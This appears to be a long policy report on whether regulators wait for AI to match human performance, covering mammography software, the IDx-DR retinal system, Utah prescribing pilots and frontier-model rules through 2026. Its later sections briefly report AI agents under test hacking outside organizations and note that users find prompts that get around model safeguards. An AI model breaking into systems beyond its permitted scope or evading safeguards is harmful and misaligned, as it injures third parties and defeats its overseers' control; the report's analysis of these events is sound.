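ImageChecker M1000, made by R2 Technology, was the first commercial system to analyze mammograms automatically. SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* describes a neural network at the system's core. Radiologists were to read each mammogram first and then look again at any areas the software had marked. The FDA received the application on 16 December 1997 and approved it on 26 June 1998.

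The evidence for approval was about how radiologists performed with the software. According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, studies showed that it raised their detection rate from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88. The company later tested an improved version on data from the same trials. Its executives predicted 14,200 extra early detections for every 100,000 cancers found by mammography, Diagnostic Imaging reported. The forecast holds only if radiologists act on the correct marks and dismiss the false ones, which are far more common because few women screened have cancer.

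Joshua Fenton and colleagues tested this in ordinary practice in 2007, using records of 222,135 women screened at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. After seven of the facilities adopted the software, specificity there, the share of women without cancer whom the test correctly clears, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, according to NEJM Clinician. False alarms therefore rose from 98 to about 128 per 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7% and the cancer detection rate did not change, Contemporary OB/GYN reported.

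That study covered an early period, when radiologists worked with film and were still learning to use the software. Neither condition applied to a much larger study of digital mammograms, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015), which compared about 496,000 exams read with software and 130,000 read without it. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, the software made no difference to specificity or to sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches. It did lead to more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early condition that often never becomes dangerous.

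By then, radiologists used the software for most American screening mammograms, at a cost of over $400 million a year. Lehman and colleagues link its rapid spread to the FDA's approval and to extra payments that Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, began making in 2002. Fenton argued in a commentary that Medicare should stop paying for the software, according to The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*. The FDA kept it legal and in 2020 moved this type of software to a lower risk class, which let new versions use the 510(k) route.

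The best result for software of this generation came from Britain, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomized trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with software could match two readers. The two readers found 199 of 227 cancers. The single reader with software found 198, but called back slightly more women for further tests. British readers see far more mammograms a year than most American radiologists, which may explain part of the difference from the American studies. The trial was evidence that the software could match a human second reader, but it came ten years after the FDA's approval, and Britain kept using two readers.

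### The first AI that diagnoses alone

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors can treat it if they find it early. IDx-DR, developed by the Iowa company IDx, examines photographs of the retina and decides whether the patient has more than a mild case, without a clinician having to look at the images. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist, and one with a negative result comes back in a year. The FDA authorized it through De Novo in April 2018, about two months after giving it priority status, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018). It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis by itself.

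*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that produced the evidence. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care practices in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye took pictures for the software after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took better and wider pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded those without knowing the software's answer. The company paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the end.

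The researchers could fully analyze 819 participants, of whom 198 had the disease:

| Measure | Minimum to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The abstract reports that the system exceeded its endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The best estimate of sensitivity was above 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial could not rule out a true sensitivity below 85%. The formal statistical test was whether sensitivity was above 75%, and the system passed it easily. It would still have passed if the software had been wrong about all 40 participants whom the Wisconsin readers could not grade, which would have lowered sensitivity to 80.7%.

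The FDA reports an unadjusted sensitivity of 87.4% (173 of 198) and specificity of 89.5% (556 of 621). The published specificity adjusts for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited.

### Who set the floors

The FDA advised Abràmoff and colleagues on the trial's endpoints, statistics and design. They discussed the 85% and 82.5% targets with the agency beforehand, and attribute them partly to regulatory requirements and partly to expected enrollment. The FDA had not published a pass mark for all companies. When it cleared a rival system, AEYE-DS, in 2022, the minimum sensitivity was lower, at 82%, and the minimum specificity was higher, at 87%, according to Innolitics' *K221183*. Because these numbers apply to one product at a time, they are closer to conditions on a permit, step four on the scale of engagement, than to a general performance standard.

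The floors also don't measure how well doctors do, because no doctor examined the trial's patients for comparison. The trial compared the system with the Wisconsin readers, who had better pictures and whose grades counted as the correct answers. A system could fall well short of those readers and still do better than an ordinary eye exam. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The 75% minimum is just above the highest of these, but the studies involved different patients. They support the claim that the system matches ophthalmologists on sensitivity, but they don't prove it, and Abràmoff and colleagues have a commercial interest in the comparison.

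Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get the recommended eye checks, so for most patients the realistic alternative is no exam. Even if ophthalmologists find 73% of cases among the patients they examine, only about 37% of all cases are found when half the patients attend. A somewhat worse test in a clinic that patients already visit could find more. This is a good reason to authorize a device before it matches specialists, since some patients would lose their sight if regulators waited for parity.

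### Exempt software and changing software

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act exempted several kinds of software from FDA regulation, including electronic health records, fitness apps and some programs that advise clinicians. An advisory program qualifies only if it doesn't analyze medical images and lets a professional check the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. A program that warns of a drug interaction and cites its source can be exempt, but IDx-DR can't because it analyzes images. The exemption depends on who makes the decision, regardless of the program's accuracy.

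The FDA has since changed how it interprets the exemption. Its 2022 guidance treated software that gives one specific recommendation as a device. In January 2026 it announced that it would generally not enforce the device rules where only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, and it also revised its guidance on wellness products. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes both documents as further explaining the definitions and applicable rules. Neither change came with a finding that the software now matched clinicians.

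In December 2022, Congress allowed companies to seek advance approval for changes to a medical device through predetermined change control plans. Normally, a company needs a new clearance for a change that could affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a pacemaker better than software that is retrained every few months. In a plan, the company lists the changes it expects to make, describes how it will test each one and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application.

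If the maker of a retinal system wants to support a new camera, its plan could require the updated software to reach 85% sensitivity on a fixed set of images from that camera. The company could release the update without another application if it passed, and the old version would stay in use if it failed. The FDA's guidance of December 2024, reissued in August 2025, explains how to write these plans for AI devices, and a draft from January 2025 covers the rest of a device's life, including monitoring after sale. One of the US vehicle safety agency's objections to standards for self-driving cars was that the technology changes too fast to test. The FDA addresses this objection by approving the test and letting the software change.

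### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that AI can match or beat doctors in screening came from a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In one group, software scored each mammogram for risk and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the low-risk exams and two read the high-risk ones. In the other group, two radiologists read every exam without AI.

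Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and false alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the most dangerous, were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results from 2023, AI had cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The gain in sensitivity came mostly from extra cancers found at screening. The AI group had 338 cancers found at screening and 82 that appeared before the next one, against 262 and 93 in the other group. If the AI group had also had 93 later cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain would remain. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would never have harmed the patient, but the number of later cancers, which matters most for patients, did not rise. The trial therefore shows that radiologists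 working with AI matched pairs of radiologists, but it did not measure AI working alone.

The FDA had cleared an earlier version of the software in 2018, so it allowed both generations of mammography software years before anyone tested them against two human readers. The second generation passed a much harder test than the first.

### Generative AI and the Utah pilots

A retinal system has two possible answers, so researchers can count how often each is right. A chatbot is harder to test because it can answer almost any question and may answer the same one differently the next day. In November 2024, the FDA held a meeting to ask outside advisers how to regulate devices built on generative AI. At the time, it had authorized none that used a large language model. In November 2025, it asked them about such devices for mental health. On the scale of engagement, these meetings count only as study.

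Utah moved faster under a different body of law, the state rules on who may practice medicine. Those rules let only licensed professionals prescribe, however accurate a machine might be. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can relax such a rule for one company for up to 12 months, with two possible extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. The main purpose is "to gather evidence" on whether the rule should change, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

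Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, covers renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. When the state announced it in January 2026, the company reported that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board objected in April. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, but the state kept it going.

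After about three months, a clinician still had to authorize every renewal, and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. It later tightened the condition for moving to lighter supervision from 250 renewals in total to 250 for each group of medicines.

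In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's system write first prescriptions for acne. The system can choose only among preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it does not handle severe cases. The staged checks resemble those that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set for Legion Health, another renewal service. Nolla's stages come from ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026):

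| Check by a physician | Legion Health (renewals) | Nolla Health (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Before each prescription goes out | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement required | First 100 patients |
| Afterwards, for every prescription | Next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement required | Daily, up to 500 patients |
| Afterwards, for a sample | Monthly | Weekly |

Under Legion's first stage, physicians may disagree with the system at most four times in 250. A system with a long-run agreement rate of 97% has about a one-in-eight chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the second stage, which allows nine disagreements in 1,000, so the stages together test agreement well. They are weaker at detecting rare serious errors, because a system that treats 500 patients without one could still make them in as many as about one in 170 cases.

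Agreement with clinicians is also a doubtful measure of whether a system matches them. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations, but that figure means little unless we know how often two clinicians agree about the same patient. Physicians who see the system's answer before they decide may go along with it. And agreement doesn't show whether patients' skin got better.

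The state's permission may not be enough either. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's system is a medical device and, if so, whether it had the FDA's permission. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for getting any federal permit it needs.

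### Does regulation produce the evidence of parity?

| Technology | First permission | First good evidence of parity | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early mammography software | June 1998 | October 2008, for one reader with software | Two readers |
| IDx-DR | April 2018 | 2018, indirect | Ophthalmologists in earlier studies |
| Newer mammography AI | 2018 | 2023, stronger in January 2026 | Two radiologists |
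| Prescription renewals in Utah | 2025 | None beyond agreement rates | Physicians who review the cases |

The case for the reversed story is strongest in eye screening. Abràmoff and colleagues write that nobody had previously compared an AI system with an independent reference of such quality. An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, but the figure fell to 87% in ordinary clinics. Without the FDA's demand for evidence, the company might have sold the system on the laboratory figure. Competitors followed the same path. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* reports that the maker of IDx-DR ran another trial in 2023 for a version that uses a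 handheld camera, again with FDA advice on the design.

The mammography case supports the opposite conclusion. The FDA required evidence in 1998, but the evidence it received was a forecast that proved wrong in ordinary practice. Independent researchers with public funding did the studies that corrected it, and Swedish researchers ran the 2026 trial without any American regulator requiring it. When regulators require evidence, some will exist before a product is sold, but a company has little reason to keep testing once it has permission to sell and insurers are paying.

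Utah's office is trying to correct this by making each company file monthly reports and stopping its progress if it misses a benchmark. Evidence remains scarce elsewhere. Brian Anderson, who runs the Coalition for Health AI, thinks the lack of proof that such tools work is a bigger obstacle than policy (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*).

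## Frontier AI rules written from 2021 to 2025

Lawmakers who wrote rules for general-purpose models between 2021 and 2025 could not rely on a test of one task, as the FDA does with a retinal scanner. Outside China, few authorities have to approve a model before the public can use it. Lawmakers therefore needed another reason to act and another way to decide which models to cover.

Most regulators acted before anyone had shown that the models had a dangerous capability, an ability that could cause severe harm if misused or uncontrolled. China adopted binding rules for chatbots in July 2023, and the EU adopted duties for general-purpose models in May 2024. No leading developer announced that one of its models might have reached a dangerous level until May 2025. In the United States, a federal reporting duty and a strict California bill came before that announcement, but neither survived. The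 existing state laws were enacted after it.

### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal followed a political promise, not an accident or a leap in the technology: Ursula von der Leyen had promised a law on AI before she became the Commission's president in 2019. It sorted AI by intended use, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and setting requirements for high-risk ones, such as hiring. OpenAI's GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, could write fluent paragraphs on almost anything and had no specific intended use. Under the proposal, the maker of a chatbot would mostly have had to ensure that people knew they were talking to a machine.

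Member governments saw the gap before ChatGPT existed. In May 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed duties for general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses. The Council adopted a version of this proposal on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT and too soon for the chatbot to have shaped the text.

In June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament voted for duties on the models themselves, whatever people used them for. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. In December, negotiators agreed on two tiers of duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, classed as having "systemic risk" under the AI Act, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

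The upper tier belongs at step four on the scale of engagement, because the Commission can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. It has no pass mark, so it is not a performance standard. Recital 111, part of the Act's statement of reasons, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the comparison is with other models, not with people.

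These duties began on 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission says it can demand information, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendment that delayed the high-risk rules did not change these powers. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

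### China's rules for public chatbots

On 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT came out, three Chinese agencies issued rules on "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. The rules also covered automated dialogue, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules specifically for generative AI. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, came out in July and took effect on 15 August 2023.

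A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services. The measures still appear to be in force in December 2026, under their interim title.

The April draft would have required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy. Chinese regulators thus relaxed the requirement instead of waiting for the technology to meet it. Their main concern was what chatbots might tell the public, and a chatbot can say something the government forbids without matching human performance.

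### The 2023 argument for regulating ahead

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the best-known case for regulating frontier models before they became dangerous in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published in the same month as China's final measures. They accepted that no broadly capable model yet seemed to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but thought that waiting for one would be a mistake.

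Part of the reason is that abilities can appear without warning. Developers can predict a model's overall error rate fairly well from the size of its training run, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words, have sometimes improved suddenly. Users also discover abilities after release. Some models, for example, solved more problems when told to reason step by step.

A regulator who learns of a danger after a model's release may be unable to undo it. People keep finding prompts that get around models' safeguards, and copies of a model can spread. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted its weights on several websites. Once thousands of people have copied a file, nobody can recall it the way a carmaker recalls faulty cars.

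Skeptics argue that sudden jumps in ability are partly an effect of scoring. If a test counts only perfect answers, steady improvement looks like no progress followed by a jump. Anderljung and colleagues reply that perfect answers are often what matters, just as it matters whether a self-driving car crashes. They also argue that nobody knows in advance which smoother measure would predict the jump.

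"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (2023) proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement, possibly including licenses. It also warned that such rules could reduce useful innovation, concentrate power in the licensed companies, or come to favor industry because regulators depend on its expertise. The concern about industry influence applies to the paper too, since several of the people who wrote it worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft.

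Their warning that building a regulatory regime is slow while AI moves fast has held up well. EU negotiators agreed on the duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, 32 months later.

### Why lawmakers counted computation

A law written before anyone knows which models are dangerous still has to specify which ones it covers. One option that Anderljung and colleagues described was a compute threshold, a legal trigger set by the amount of computation used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, one addition or multiplication of two numbers that the computer stores in a form like scientific notation. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total this way:

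operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. In 2024, Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

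The EU set its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, and American lawmakers have used 10²⁶. A chip commonly used for training in 2023 performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so it would need about 800 years to reach the EU threshold. Ten thousand such chips would reach it in about a month and the American threshold in about ten months. Meta's model is above the EU threshold and below the American one.

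Lawmakers chose to measure training computation largely because they can get the figure in time to act on it. Anderljung and colleagues knew of no rigorous way to tell before training whether a model would have dangerous capabilities, but a company has to plan and pay for its computation in advance. For this reason, Recital 112 of the AI Act says developers should notify the AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Computation is also an objective measure, and a high threshold exempts small developers. In 2023, 10²⁶ operations would have cost around $100 million or more, so a company that could afford the training could probably afford to comply.

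A fixed computation threshold also goes out of date. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula, as some sums in American law rise with inflation. Article 51 of the AI Act instead requires the Commission to amend its threshold when necessary, and the threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text of July 2026. It is not obvious whether a threshold should fall or rise. It should fall as methods improve if the aim is to catch dangerous models, but rise as companies build larger models if the aim is to catch only the most advanced ones.

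### The American executive order and its revocation

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 contained the first American rule for frontier models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, their protection of the weights, and the results of safety tests. This reporting duty is step three on the scale.

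*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) notes that the duty covered only systems more advanced than any that then existed. GPT-4, then the strongest public model, was probably above the EU's threshold and well below the American one. In the months before officials wrote the American rule, the White House had met the heads of AI companies, the Senate had held hearings on AI, and several developers had made voluntary safety pledges.

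The Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of regular reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it on the grounds that it hindered innovation. That reason was unrelated to the models' capabilities, which were increasing quickly at the time. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* notes that no federal law has regulated the development of frontier models since then.

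### When capability comes from later training or from reasoning

The 2023 thresholds were based on the idea that a model's ability comes mostly from pretraining, a single enormous training run on text. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this was changing. Companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large runs, but models kept improving through other methods. If so, laws that target large runs could miss the next dangerous model.

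One of these methods is further training after the main run, such as on problems whose answers a computer can check. The laws cover much of this: Recital 111 counts fine-tuning and generating synthetic data toward the EU's total, and California's current law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The difficulty comes when one company releases a model just below the threshold and another trains it further. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw this and suggested minimal conditions on the open release of models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold.

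Reasoning at run time is harder to regulate under these laws. A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times, before it answers. A user who pays for more of this gets better results from the same model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example of an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once, but perhaps only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer. The second model would then be a factor of ten below even the EU's threshold. Ansari compared the EU, American and British regimes and found that none imposes any duty based on computation at run time.

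In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord takes the problem seriously but notes that many ways of using extra computation at run time stop helping after a point. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times as much might be unable to use most of it. As a possible fix, he suggests a second, lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models with the further training that lets them benefit from long reasoning.

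Counting run-time computation directly would probably make a worse law. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that several organizations can run the same agent in parallel without knowing about each other, so nobody could add up the total. The gain from extra reasoning also varies with the task and the model.

Defenders of thresholds mostly concede that the measure is crude. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats it as a first filter that selects models for closer checks, such as capability tests. It is acceptable for a filter to miss some models if an authority can add them later, as the Commission can under Article 51. California's law gives no authority that power, and at least one important developer fell outside it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the latest models from China's DeepSeek were below the threshold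 of 10²⁶ operations, though American government tests had found them far easier to hijack than rival models. This weakness in safeguards does not prove greater ability, but it is a risk that the threshold did not detect.

The objection is a good reason to add other triggers, but a much weaker reason not to act early, because a regulator who waits for proof would also have to decide which models to watch in the meantime.

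### California and New York

California's SB 1047 would have been the strictest American law of the period. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, maintain the ability to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

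Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he never said that the models were too weak to regulate.

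Newsom then convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Senator Scott Wiener, who had sponsored SB 1047, rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow the report. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns.

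SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection to judging models by size cannot have been decisive. The biggest difference from the earlier bill is that SB 53 demands much less. It requires disclosure but not a shutdown switch, and it does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, so it is mostly at step three. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* notes that much of it codifies what the major companies already claimed to do. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. This evidence fits the explanation from industry demand better than any explanation based on performance.

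New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the public will not be able to obtain the reports under the state's records law. The state opened registration in November 2026, and its attorney general set up an enforcement unit a week later, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

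Both state laws still stand as of December 2026, and Illinois has since passed its own. The federal government has actively opposed such state laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. SB 53 did not cover the first cases of AI agents hacking outside organizations, which happened in the summer of 2026 (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

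### What models could do when each rule passed

In January 2024 OpenAI published a test of whether GPT-4 helped people plan a biological attack. Half of the 100 participants, a mix of trained biologists and students, could use the model as well as the internet. They did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. That September, OpenAI rated its reasoning model o1 a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons, one level below the rating that would have required stronger safeguards before release under its policy.

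On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar step with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies described these steps as precautions and had no definitive proof that the models could give such help. Stronger evidence of danger came in November, when Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a hacking campaign.

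| Rule | Decided | Step | What models could then do | Time from Anthropic's announcement of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures | July 2023 | 4 | Pass some professional exams | 22 months before |
| US executive order | October 2023 | 3 | The same; none above 10²⁶ | 19 months before |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | May 2024 | 4 | Give little or no measurable help with weapons | 12 months before |
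| California SB 1047, vetoed | September 2024 | 4 | Reason at length; o1 rated "medium" risk | 8 months before |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | 3 | Possibly help a novice make a weapon | 4 months after |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 3 | The same, and run much of a hacking campaign | 7 months after |

Regulators did not wait for strong evidence of danger. The strictest rules came first, and the lightest laws passed when that evidence was strongest. Even the state laws were early if the test is whether the risks had been documented. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy and notes that risks which had been hypothetical became documented in the year after it passed.

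### ChatGPT as a trigger

The timing of these rules suggests that they were prompted by an obvious leap in general ability more than by proof that the models were dangerous. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. China published its draft measures in April 2023, the White House summoned AI companies in May, and the European Parliament voted for obligations covering models in June. Schuett and colleagues note that the British government also turned its attention to frontier AI in early 2023.

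Frontier AI rules provide the best evidence in any of the four fields for a link between visible performance and regulation. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test takers on a simulated American bar exam. A later analysis by Eric Martínez put it closer to the 62nd percentile of first-time test takers, still above the median. But neither the AI Act nor the American order makes any duty depend on such a score.

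Much of ChatGPT's ability also predated its release. OpenAI had built it from a model that finished training in early 2022, and developers could already pay to use similar models. The release that November let anyone try one for free, and by one estimate 100 million people were doing so two months later. If ability alone had moved governments, they should have reacted months earlier. The episode fits Kingdon's account of policy windows better than the idea that officials were waiting for a given level of skill. The EU had been negotiating a law for 19 months when ChatGPT appeared, and could add to it. The US Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, and the president acted alone.

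Evidence of danger had less effect when it came only from companies' own announcements. The US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation on 22 May 2025, the same day that Anthropic announced its precautions for Claude Opus 4. The Senate removed the ban in July, mostly over states' rights and consumer protection. Evidence of danger probably influenced the rules only in California. The state's expert report noted that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft of March 2025, partly because of developers' own disclosures, and Wiener expanded SB 53 three weeks later. But the process in California had begun with the veto in September 2024.

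## Government action in 2026, after frontier models showed dangerous abilities

Before 2026, the evidence that frontier models were dangerous was largely companies' own precautions and one disclosed hacking campaign. In the spring of 2026, models became so good at hacking that their makers kept them from the public. In the summer, AI agents that companies were testing broke into outside organizations. If showing a dangerous capability were enough to produce binding rules, the United States, home to the companies involved, should have written some by December.

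By then the federal government had imposed one binding restriction on the use of frontier models, which applied to a single company and lasted 18 days. Congress had passed no law on such models, and the rest of the federal response depended on the companies' consent. American rulemaking is too slow for eight months to refute the sufficiency claim, but the order of events is good evidence of what moved officials.

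### From Mythos to the June executive order

In early April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking skills that the company gave it only to selected partners, in a cybersecurity program called Project Glasswing. OpenAI set up a similar program, Daybreak. Fortune (2026) reported that the abilities of both companies' models alarmed Washington. Officials could also rely on the government's own tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

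For a few weeks, prior approval looked possible. On 4 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (quoted by the blogger stephenvantran, 2026). President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) reports that Trump said he did not want to endanger America's lead. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version. Evidence about the models had hardly changed in those 12 days, so objections inside Trump's circle probably explain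 why the order became weaker.

Under the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) tests models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The NSA director decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

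This trigger depends on what a model can do, so it could catch a dangerous model that falls below the compute thresholds in the state laws and the EU's AI Act. But because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it compares models with human hackers or how high the threshold is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

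### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the letter barred all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from using the company's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. It restored Mythos 5 to some trusted partners on 26 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

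Lutnick relied on export law. The department can privately tell one company that it needs a license for certain exports, and it has often done so to stop sales of chips to particular buyers in China. No earlier letter had been nearly as broad as this one, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The letter also contradicted the administration's policy. A year earlier, the department had announced that it would rescind President Biden's export controls on AI models, saying they would stifle innovation.

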